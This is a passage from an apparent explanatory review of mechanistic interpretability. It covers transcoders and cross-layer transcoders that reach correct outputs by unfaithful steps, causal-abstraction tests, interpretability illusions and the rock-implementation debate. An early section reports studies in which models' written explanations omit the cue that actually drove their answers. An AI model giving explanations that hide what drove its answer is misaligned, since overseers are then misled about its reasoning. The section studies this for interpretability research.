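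People can also be wrong about how they reached a decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an experiment in which participants chose between photographs of faces, and many then gave reasons for choosing a face they had not picked. The paper distinguishes reporting what information went into a decision from explaining how it led to the outcome. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly reported that 6 and 9 mattered, but did not correctly report how it got from them to 95.

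An accurate report can also be weak evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose a mechanical calculator is labeled "this machine carries". The label is true, but it would stay the same if an engineer rebuilt the machine to add another way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore distinguishes accuracy, which requires the report to describe the internal state correctly, from grounding, which requires that changing the state would change the report.

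*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets out what evidence would establish that an explanation draws on the cause of an answer. Eftekharizadeh gave four models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models, at most 1.8% of the explanations mentioned the expert.

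A cue can influence an explanation that never mentions it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models. In the strongest case among the first three, a direction in the model's internal numbers identified the cued option very accurately (R² = 0.95), and changing the model along that direction changed how it began its explanation. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for the cues and fitted a new direction in the same way, the new direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real and scrambled directions had changed it by different amounts, so the comparison wasn't fair.

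We can apply the same standard to carrying. To show that a model carries, researchers would have to insert a carry into a sum that has none, such as 31 + 54, and see the answer change from 85 to 95. Finding that a probe can detect when a sum involves a carry isn't enough. A direction fitted to scrambled labels should also have much less effect, even when it changes the model by the same amount. Together, these results would show that the model's explanation of its method is accurate. To show that the explanation is also grounded, researchers would have to change the carry while holding the answer fixed, and see the explanation change.

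A model that failed these tests might still carry, because it could represent the carry somewhere else or in another form. To show that it doesn't carry, we would need evidence of another method that accounts for the answer. The trace of 36 + 59 provides some of that evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although a weaker carrying process could still run alongside the two paths.

Later models may report their methods better. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that developers can train models to describe the rules they have learned. In its own experiments, faithful self-reports appeared suddenly, long after the models had learned to make the decisions they reported. The experiments tested whether the models used the same internal computation to decide and to report, so a plausible report was not enough.

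## Replacement models that reach the right outputs by different steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation of 36 + 59 through a trained substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons. A good substitute gives nearly the same outputs as the original, but it may reach them by steps that the original doesn't take.

### Why researchers replace a network's layers

Researchers use replacement models because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason. In superposition, a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them.

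An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes the numbers at one point in a network as a combination of a few features from a large set. This shows what the numbers contain, but not how the next layer transforms them. On one input, a feature for Polish surnames may help activate another feature after the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that on a different input, the first feature might fire without the second. A finding about one input is therefore a poor basis for general claims about the model.

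A transcoder replaces the layer itself. Each of its features has an encoder, a list of weights that determines when the feature fires, and a decoder, a list of numbers that the feature adds to the layer's output. A researcher can calculate how strongly one feature acts directly on a later one from the first feature's decoder and the second's encoder. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original layer's output and to keep few features active, but not to compute that output the way the original layer does.

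Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can add to the output of that layer and every later one. With all its layers of neurons replaced, an 18-layer research model still chose the same next word or word fragment on 50% of the test prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts that the original answered wrongly or with high confidence.)

Because this leaves a large gap, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study. At each layer they add the difference between the original's output and the replacement's, and they hold the attention weights at the original's values. The corrected outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt, but the correction would ensure this however badly the features described the original. They acknowledge that the match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. The circuit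 they draw is the replacement's, so the claim that it also holds for the original is a hypothesis to test by intervention.

When the researchers tested the corrected replacement by making the same change in it and in the original, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer.

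### A feature that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that moving from autoencoders to transcoders was a bigger change than he had realised. An autoencoder only has to describe a network's internal numbers, and a clumsy description can still be true. A transcoder performs a computation, so it can work differently from the original network and fail on unfamiliar inputs, even if its features are easy to name and its outputs are accurate on familiar inputs.

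Olah's toy model shows that a replacement model can diverge from the original even when each layer has its own transcoder. He thinks there is a limit to how far they can diverge, though, because each transcoder has to get from its layer's input to its output in a single step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same data in memory after every operation would probably be the same program.

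The original network in the toy model computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each number in the training data was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the two ReLUs that the original uses for each number.

Olah then made one input recur. This input, p, has a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, and in the main example it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now developed an extra feature that fires on p and outputs p:

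p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Here x is the whole input list, p · x is the sum of its first three numbers, and training sets the values of λ and b. For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the input p gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the feature correctly outputs a 1 in each of the three positions. If only two of the three numbers are 1 and the third is 0, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 and the feature is inactive.

The original treats the three numbers separately, so it has nothing like this feature. The transcoder's ordinary features for the three numbers also no longer fired on p. A feature that depends only on the first number responds the same way to p as to an input where the first number is the only 1. The transcoder's feature for the first number must therefore depend on other numbers too, which the original's neurons don't.

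The transcoder developed this feature because training penalises it for having many features active. Handling p the way the original does takes three active features, while the memorising feature does it with one. Using fewer features matters only if p appears often and the penalty is strong. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

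A memorising feature can also be correct. Olah thinks language models very likely memorise some of their data, and a faithful transcoder should then have features for what they memorised. But if a passage appears often in the transcoder's training data, the transcoder may have a feature for it even if the model never memorised it, so a researcher can't infer from the feature alone that the model memorised the passage.

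### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The original and the transcoder give the same output on p, but they respond differently to a small change. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original's first three outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1. The memorising feature's activation also rises to 1.1, but it writes to all three positions, so the transcoder's outputs become 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1.

The Jacobian is a table of such slopes, one for each pair of input and output. For the first three numbers of p, the original's table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while in this example every entry of the memorising feature's table is 1. Olah retrained the transcoder with a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians, which he estimated from random directions because computing the full tables takes a lot of computation. The memorising feature disappeared, although the features for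 the first three numbers were still slightly inaccurate.

Olah has a more general reason to look at Jacobians. Different weights can implement the same mechanism in a ReLU layer. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, doesn't change how the layer works. Such changes also leave the Jacobian the same. The Jacobian is a sum of one term for each active neuron, built from that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

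Olah describes limits to matching Jacobians. A transcoder can match the Jacobian spuriously if some of its features have large weights and a very negative bias (a constant added to a feature's summed input before the ReLU). These features are barely active, so the usual penalty on them is small, but they still produce large slopes. A penalty closer to a count of active features makes this harder.

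A perfect match may not be desirable. Suppose the original model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles, and he sees no point in copying the small ones. He presents the whole note as very preliminary.

Olah divides complaints about transcoders into two kinds. Some are about mechanistic faithfulness, meaning whether a transcoder captures the mechanisms the model uses. The rest are about simplicity, since a transcoder might capture a real mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, for instance by using many separate features to approximate one continuous shape. The extra complexity makes the model harder to understand, but researchers can still learn true things about it. Olah is more worried about unfaithfulness,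 though he says many complaints involve both.

The traced addition circuit may be both an inefficient and an unfaithful description of the model's method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. For addition, transcoders produce lookup features for particular combinations of inputs, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix. If these features only divide the helix's movement into small pieces, they describe it accurately but inefficiently. They are also unfaithful if they respond to changes in the inputs differently from the model.

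### A shortcut past the second step

Olah's limit on divergence depends on replacing one layer at a time, so cross-layer transcoders loosen it. Researchers like them because they produce shorter circuits. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders for separate layers showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. This is convenient if successive layers only repeat or strengthen the same feature. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other, and these interactions did not appear in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the interactions also occur in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

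Researchers can't settle whether a replacement model follows the same steps as the original if they don't know the original's true circuit. Lange and colleagues therefore set the weights of a small network by hand in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

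The network takes two steps. Four neurons in the first layer compute

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and one neuron in the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for the other pair. When the two values differ within each pair, e, f, g and h add up to 2, and i = 1. Otherwise they add up to at most 1, and i = 0.

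The cross-layer transcoder had 32 features available for each layer. After training on all 16 possible inputs, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features fired. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs with the answer yes, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four each detected a match in one of the pairs and cancelled the contributions that would have been wrong. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the two steps, and the second one read only e, f, g and h.

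Intervening on e would expose the difference. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the original computes e = 1 and g = 1, and outputs yes. If we force e to 0 before the second layer uses it, the total falls to 1 and the output becomes no. According to the circuit drawn from the cross-layer transcoder, the output comes directly from the inputs, so changing e should have no effect.

The transcoder produces the correct values of e, f, g, h and i on every input, but the replacement computes i without using the other four.

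### Why the shortcut is cheap

Lange and colleagues argue that the training objective favours such shortcuts, even though a network with one layer usually needs many more units than a deeper network to do the same job. In a cross-layer transcoder, the objective mainly penalises activating a feature. Letting an active feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty.

Some transcoders allow a fixed number of features to be active at a time, and for these an extra decoder costs nothing at all. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty for each feature is

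tanh(c × length of all its decoders joined together × activation)

where c is a constant (not the input of that name). The length of joined lists grows slowly. Two decoders of length 1 have a joint length of √2, or about 1.41, and nine have a joint length of 3. The tanh function then flattens large values. With c and the activation both equal to 1, one feature that writes to two layers costs 0.89, while two features that write to one layer each cost 1.52. A shortcut that reproduces the outputs equally well can therefore win.

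This explains why the transcoder may leave out a step, but it doesn't show how often that happens in language models. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a table of eight features can cover them all. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a lookup table may be infeasible when inputs are more varied, and that the transcoder would then have to keep the intermediate steps.

### Signs of shortcuts in language models

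If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in language models, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. Lange and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and found that the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer under otherwise matched conditions, the number of active features was similar in every layer.

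They also compared circuits for Google's Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. With separate transcoders, the contribution to the model's top prediction built up steadily from layer to layer. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

These results fit the theory, but they could also come from the harmless merging that cross-layer transcoders are meant to do. A feature that stays the same from the first layer to the eleventh should appear only once, in the first layer, which also moves activity into the early layers. Lange and colleagues make the same point when they discuss the design, and they call the evidence indirect because the true circuits are unknown. In the Gemma comparison, the two kinds of transcoder also came from different teams, so differences in training may have contributed.

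The most specific example comes from the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B can recite. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The separate transcoders showed two groups of features working together. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model combines general knowledge of English with some memory of the licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the second group. Most of its circuit ran directly from early features for particular words, as if the model had simply memorised the text.

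To check the missing features, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs. The features fired at the expected place in 11 of them, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and caused a similar change in a licence the researchers had made up.

This is good evidence that something in the model affects the tense of the verb and isn't specific to the MIT License. It is weaker evidence about which circuit is right. Lange and colleagues concede that the model might use a shallow lookup for the memorised text, in which case the cross-layer transcoder would be faithful and the separate ones would have added an intermediate step that the model doesn't take. One reader of an online version objected that the example might show only that a transcoder missed one feature. Lange and colleagues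 replied that they are working on more cases.

A replacement model that takes different steps from the original could mislead researchers about how the original reasons. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that when Gemma 2 2B was given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". Their graph also showed shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. If a replacement model can create shortcuts that the original lacks, finding one in the graph isn't enough to show that the original has it.

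### Attempts at a more faithful replacement

Lange and colleagues' most direct proposed remedy is to penalize each decoder separately, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers is about nine times the penalty for writing to one, rather than three times. They hadn't tried this when they published. Jakob Hansen reported in a comment that he had tried a similar penalty on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 language models. It made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers and made training harder to tune. His trial was small and informal, but it suggests that the low penalty for writing to extra layers may not be the whole explanation.

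Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, for example the next five. This would prevent longer shortcuts but still allow those within that range, and a feature that really persists across more layers would have to appear more than once.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues change the units instead. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction when it fires. In their design, an active unit multiplies the layer's whole input by its own matrix, so the direction it writes in depends on that input. In principle, one such unit could rotate a circle of numbers, whereas a transcoder would need a separate lookup feature for each case.

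Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared Jacobians on the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had used. Their replacement matched the original layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. Larger transcoders also seemed to match it worse than smaller ones, although they are usually better at reproducing outputs. One reason is that a transcoder with 50 active features can build its Jacobian from only 50 simple terms, while a unit with its own matrix can contribute many. But the new units are harder to interpret, and some appeared to do nothing useful, such as a "France" unit that carried information from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The researchers call the work preliminary.

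In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked how much of a transcoder corresponds to anything in the original layer. In 13 publicly available transcoders, they found features whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these neuron-like features accounted for over half of all feature activity.

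In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-like features alone matched the layer equally well, while the rest reached about 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were neuron-like.

Olah expects even a good transcoder to leave out the small components of the Jacobian, so a figure of 0.3 doesn't prove that the transcoder is unfaithful. The comparison within the transcoder is stronger evidence, because the features that resemble no neuron add almost nothing to the match. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that these features don't help explain how the layer responds locally. But they tested only small changes, not larger interventions, and they found transcoders much better than neurons at picking out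 particular two-word phrases. They aren't sure whether the original model represents those phrases.

They also looked at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly merged the work of neurons in several layers might not closely resemble any one of them.

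Some results favor transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test network whose true features are known. Transcoders recovered the directions in which those features write with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for autoencoders. The suggested explanation is that a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does to its input, while an autoencoder can do well with any convenient description of the layer's output. Transcoders can still miss part of the mechanism, even when they do better than autoencoders.

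### Whether the steps matter when the predictions agree

One reader of the toy network study cared about unfaithfulness only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The cross-layer transcoder was right on all 16 inputs it was built for, so the reader wanted to see it fail on others, such as those with values other than 1 and −1.

A lookup table written by hand shows what such a failure could look like. Four neurons in a single layer can compute

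ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3), ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

and their sum equals i on all 16 inputs. Now set a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. In the original, e = 2 and the other three first-layer neurons are 0, so i = 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a yes. The lookup table gives 0. Someone who knew the original's two steps could have predicted its odd answer, because the second step checks only the total and not whether it comes from both pairs. (This isn't the table that the transcoder learned, which may fail elsewhere.)

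Lange agreed that the test was a good idea, but not that faithfulness is the same as being right about new inputs. Two models could both multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same answer to every new input, but a description of one model's steps would be false of the other. A second reader thought that a single layer could do the whole task faithfully. Lange replied that it could not, because the real circuit has two steps. In his view, the purpose of a cross-layer transcoder is to show how the original model solved the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction.

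The strongest argument for the first reader's view is that people study circuits to predict what a model will do in untested situations. If two accounts agree about what it will do in every possible situation, choosing the wrong one can't lead to a wrong prediction. Researchers can also measure whether an explanation meets this reader's standard, whereas a claim about "the real steps" can be hard to make precise without an agreed level of detail.

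The strongest argument for Lange's view is that nobody can check every possible input to a language model. If researchers know that a replacement takes the same steps as the model, they have a reason to trust it on inputs they haven't tried. Agreement on the inputs they have tried is a much weaker reason. Some questions are also about the steps themselves. The examples in his study are whether a model calculated or remembered its answer to a maths problem, and whether the reasoning it writes out is the reasoning it used.

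The two positions are closer than they seem if predictions about interventions count as well as predictions about inputs. If a program multiplies by repeated addition, changing its running total halfway through affects the answer in a way that couldn't be predicted from the school method. In the toy network, a researcher who trusted the cross-layer circuit would expect removing the second-layer neuron to do no harm, and would be wrong even on the original 16 inputs. The reader's comment is only about new inputs, so it leaves open whether such a mistake would count. The mistake would matter in practice to anyone who wants to edit a model or monitor one of its intermediate results, even if the two circuits agreed on every input.

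## Tests of whether a description matches the network's steps

Causal abstraction is a general method for using interventions to test descriptions of a network's steps. Researchers propose an algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts.

### Swapping intermediate values

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The network could add a and b first and then c, or it could add b and c first and then a. Both algorithms give the same total for every input, so nobody can tell from the outputs alone which one the network uses.

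Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks that a group of its neurons holds a + b. She runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 7). Then she reruns the base input, replacing that group's activations with those from the source run. If the group holds a + b, the network should add 4 + 5 = 9 to the base's 3 and output 12. If it holds b + c, the network should add 5 + 7 = 12 to the base's 1 and output 13. This swap is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching in which the researcher also makes the matching swap in the proposed algorithm, to predict what the network should output.

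The test can distinguish two algorithms only if they predict different outputs for the chosen source. Geiger and colleagues use (4, 5, 6), for which both algorithms predict 12. The predictions match whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source. Using (4, 5, 7) separates these two algorithms but doesn't distinguish b + c from a + c, while (2, 4, 7) distinguishes all three sums.

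| Source input (base is 1, 2, 3) | Output if the group holds a + b | Output if it holds b + c | Output if it holds a + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 2, 4, 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 |

A single correct prediction could be a coincidence, so the algorithm has to be right for every pair of base and source. If the input is three numbers, each from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. For larger problems, researchers sample pairs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

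A perfect score shows that the group holds the value of a + b and that the rest of the network uses it. A probe alone can't show this, as Geiger and colleagues point out. But a perfect score doesn't show how the network computed a + b. Clock and Pizza networks both compute the position of the sum on a circle, so swapping that position wouldn't distinguish them. A useful test has to target a quantity that only one of the two procedures computes.

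Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on two networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another. One was based on BERT, an early transformer language model, and answered 88% of the test questions correctly. The other was an LSTM, an older kind of network, and answered 46% correctly. The BERT network partly matched the tree-shaped algorithm that generated the correct answers, but the LSTM didn't. This is evidence that the BERT network computes some of the algorithm's intermediate results. But because the LSTM failed at the task, the comparison doesn't show whether the method can distinguish two networks that both succeed but use different steps.

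Later work extended the approach. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes activation patching, steering and several other techniques in one framework. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions during training to give a network the structure of a chosen algorithm.

### Requiring every step to match

*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) studies a small transformer and sets out axioms that a description of a whole network should satisfy. It divides the network into components, usually layers, and the description into the same number of steps. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the description's terms, and another translates those terms back into activations. The four main axioms must hold for every step, on all but a small fraction of inputs.

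| Axiom | What the description computes | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Every step up to this one, starting from the input | The network's state after this step |
| Component equivalence | This step alone, starting from the network's own state | The network's state after this step |
| Prefix replaceability | Every step up to this one, after which the network finishes | The network's output |
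| Component replaceability | This step alone, while the network does the rest | The network's output |

Testing each step alone isn't enough, because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the whole description can be wrong on 10%. Palumbo and colleagues note that the evidence Nanda and colleagues gave for their account of modular addition resembles what the two component axioms call for. Nanda and colleagues didn't run their described steps one after another, as the prefix axioms require.

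The replaceability axioms complement interchange interventions. An interchange intervention inserts a value from a different input to see whether the output changes accordingly. To test the replaceability axioms, researchers insert the value that the description gives for the same input. This rebuilds the network's state from the description, so anything the network needs but the description omits will be missing, and the output should get worse.

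Palumbo and colleagues studied a transformer that judged whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula, such as "(p or q) and (q or not r)", true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas, each with ten clauses and up to five variables. They report that the first layer reads the clauses and the second checks different assignments, of which there are at most 32. Computer scientists know faster methods that also give the right answer, so no one could have predicted the network's steps from the theory of the problem.

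Palumbo and colleagues present evidence that their description satisfies the axioms, which they regard as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The functions that translate between the network and the description matter a great deal, because a powerful enough translation could perform some of the computation that the description attributes to the network.

### Effects that travel by an unused route

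An intervention can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use the part the researcher changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) how this can happen when researchers swap activations along only one direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons.

Suppose a network with a two-neuron layer should output 1 for input A and −1 for input B, and the answer reaches the output by a route that bypasses this layer. The layer's activations are (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. The rest of the network does not use the first neuron's activation and adds twice the second neuron's activation to the output. The second neuron's activation is 0 for both inputs, so the layer contributes nothing to either answer.

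Now suppose a researcher swaps only the part of the activations along the diagonal direction (1, 1). That part is (0.5, 0.5) for A and (−0.5, −0.5) for B. Putting A's part into B changes B's activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output becomes −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, which is the answer for A. The reverse swap changes A's answer to −1. The diagonal therefore gets a perfect score on the interchange test and seems to be where the network stores the difference between A and B.

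The diagonal combines two unrelated directions. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second neuron's direction dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. Swapping all of the layer's activations exposes the problem, because the second neuron stays at 0 and the output doesn't change.

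They found the same pattern in a language model completing sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". Using an automated search, they found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry information about the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little. They also argue that edits to a model's factual knowledge can work by activating a dormant route, whether or not the edited weights stored the fact.

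Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that such a layer might instead contain two directions that both carry the information and whose effects on the output cancel. They think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Under either description, the layer in the two-neuron example has no overall effect on the answer. It would therefore be wrong to say that the network normally gets its answer through this layer, even though intervening on the diagonal reliably controls the output.

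Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method. For the same task, they found another direction, this one in the stream of numbers that all layers share, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider interventions on that stream less prone to the illusion.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether standard tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed the XOR of two inputs.

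In one study, researchers looked for circuits by deleting parts of a network in every possible way, and found 85 that still gave the right answers on their own. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent labellings per circuit. In a separate search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that passed the interchange test perfectly. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 different mappings onto the network.

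Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the numbers, but fewer than 2% of the networks of different sizes had exactly one perfect mapping.

The counts overstate how much some of these explanations conflict. A neuron that adds two inputs of 0 or 1 can output 0, 1 or 2. If we count both 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron looks like an OR gate, and if we count only 2, it looks like an AND gate. Either label may fit the rest of the circuit, but the neuron computes a sum. Méloux and colleagues also count two mappings as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which could happen because the network runs that algorithm twice. A circuit that still works after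 the rest of the network is removed may not be what the intact network relies on.

The results still show that passing a test isn't enough to establish one coarser description of the network's arithmetic over another. The arithmetic itself isn't in doubt, since anyone can read the network's weights.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who wants only to predict and control a network could accept several explanations of it. Physicists already use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different quantities but make identical predictions. For anyone who wants a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest will work, because it seems wrong to reject an explanation for having one extra node. They think it would help to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including parts it would otherwise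 leave out.

Researchers can also choose interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree, as (2, 4, 7) separates three candidates that (4, 5, 6) does not. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Their method repeatedly picks an intervention that separates at least two candidates and discards the candidates that predict the wrong result. It stops when no permitted intervention up to a set cost could separate the rest. If the initial candidates included a correct description, every remaining candidate is then guaranteed to predict the results of all permitted interventions up to that cost, including those nobody ran.

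One method was tested on networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which the ink colour varied with the digit's size. Networks that relied on shape and networks that relied on colour gave the same answers on these images. The method used an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what each network was responding to.

The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate descriptions is correct. In some cases, the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, so the guarantees about that unit could be void without any warning. Khanzadeh and colleagues exposed 69% of these failures by running twenty extra interventions chosen at random. Random checks are therefore useful even after a careful comparison of the candidates, because all of them may share a mistake.

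### When the mapping does the work

A proposed algorithm's variables rarely match individual neurons, so researchers transform a layer's activations and look for the variables in the result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this transformation an alignment map. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, almost any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on almost any network that solves the task.

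The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The three-number network shows roughly how such a map can succeed. Suppose the network adds b and c first. Its activations still identify the whole input, so a complicated map can compute a + b from them and put the result in a separate coordinate. When the researcher replaces the base's 3 with the source's 9, the map turns the altered coordinates back into activations, and it can produce activations that make the network output 12. The test then gives a perfect score for a + b, though the network never computed it. The map did the addition and also relied on information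 about how the rest of the network responds.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs either both match or both differ, as in the four-input network, but with lists of numbers in place of 0s and 1s. The algorithm that checks each pair separately scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones when the maps were linear, which only rotate or reflect the activations. It scored almost perfectly in every layer with a non-linear map. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

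For language models, the researchers tested an algorithm for working out who Kristi gave something to. It has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Their maps aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size they tried, and also aligned it with trained models too small to learn the task. A perfect score from such a map therefore doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

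In practice, not every algorithm succeeded. On the matching-pairs task, one that copied the first item and then computed the answer stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small in this case.

### A rock that runs every program

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules.

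Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, while a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define A as "1 or 3" and B as "2 or 4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. We could match any other sequence by grouping the rock's states differently. The interpreter supplies all the structure, as with an unrestricted alignment map.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the rock must not only go through the right sequence of states once, but also be disposed to make the right transitions from states it didn't happen to enter. He found that this requirement alone excludes too little, because a system with little more than a clock and a dial could meet it for simple automata. His main remedy was to describe each state of a computation as having several parts. Each part has to correspond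 to a separate part of the object, and the parts have to affect one another as the program specifies, in every combination. A rock is extremely unlikely to meet this requirement for any but the simplest programs.

Interchange interventions meet much of Chalmers's first requirement, because they test what the network would do with combinations of values that no single input produces. Sutter and colleagues show that a sufficiently complicated map between the network and an algorithm can still pass these tests. Chalmers's other requirement, that the algorithm's variables correspond to separate parts of the system, addresses their case more directly. Their maps mix all the neurons in a layer, so the variables are separate after the transformation but needn't correspond to separate parts of the network.

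### Restrictions that restore content

The strictest remedy is to give each variable its own neurons, as Chalmers's requirement suggests. Singling out neurons has some justification, since a ReLU layer applies its rule to each one separately. But in a network with superposition, this restriction would reject correct descriptions along with false ones.

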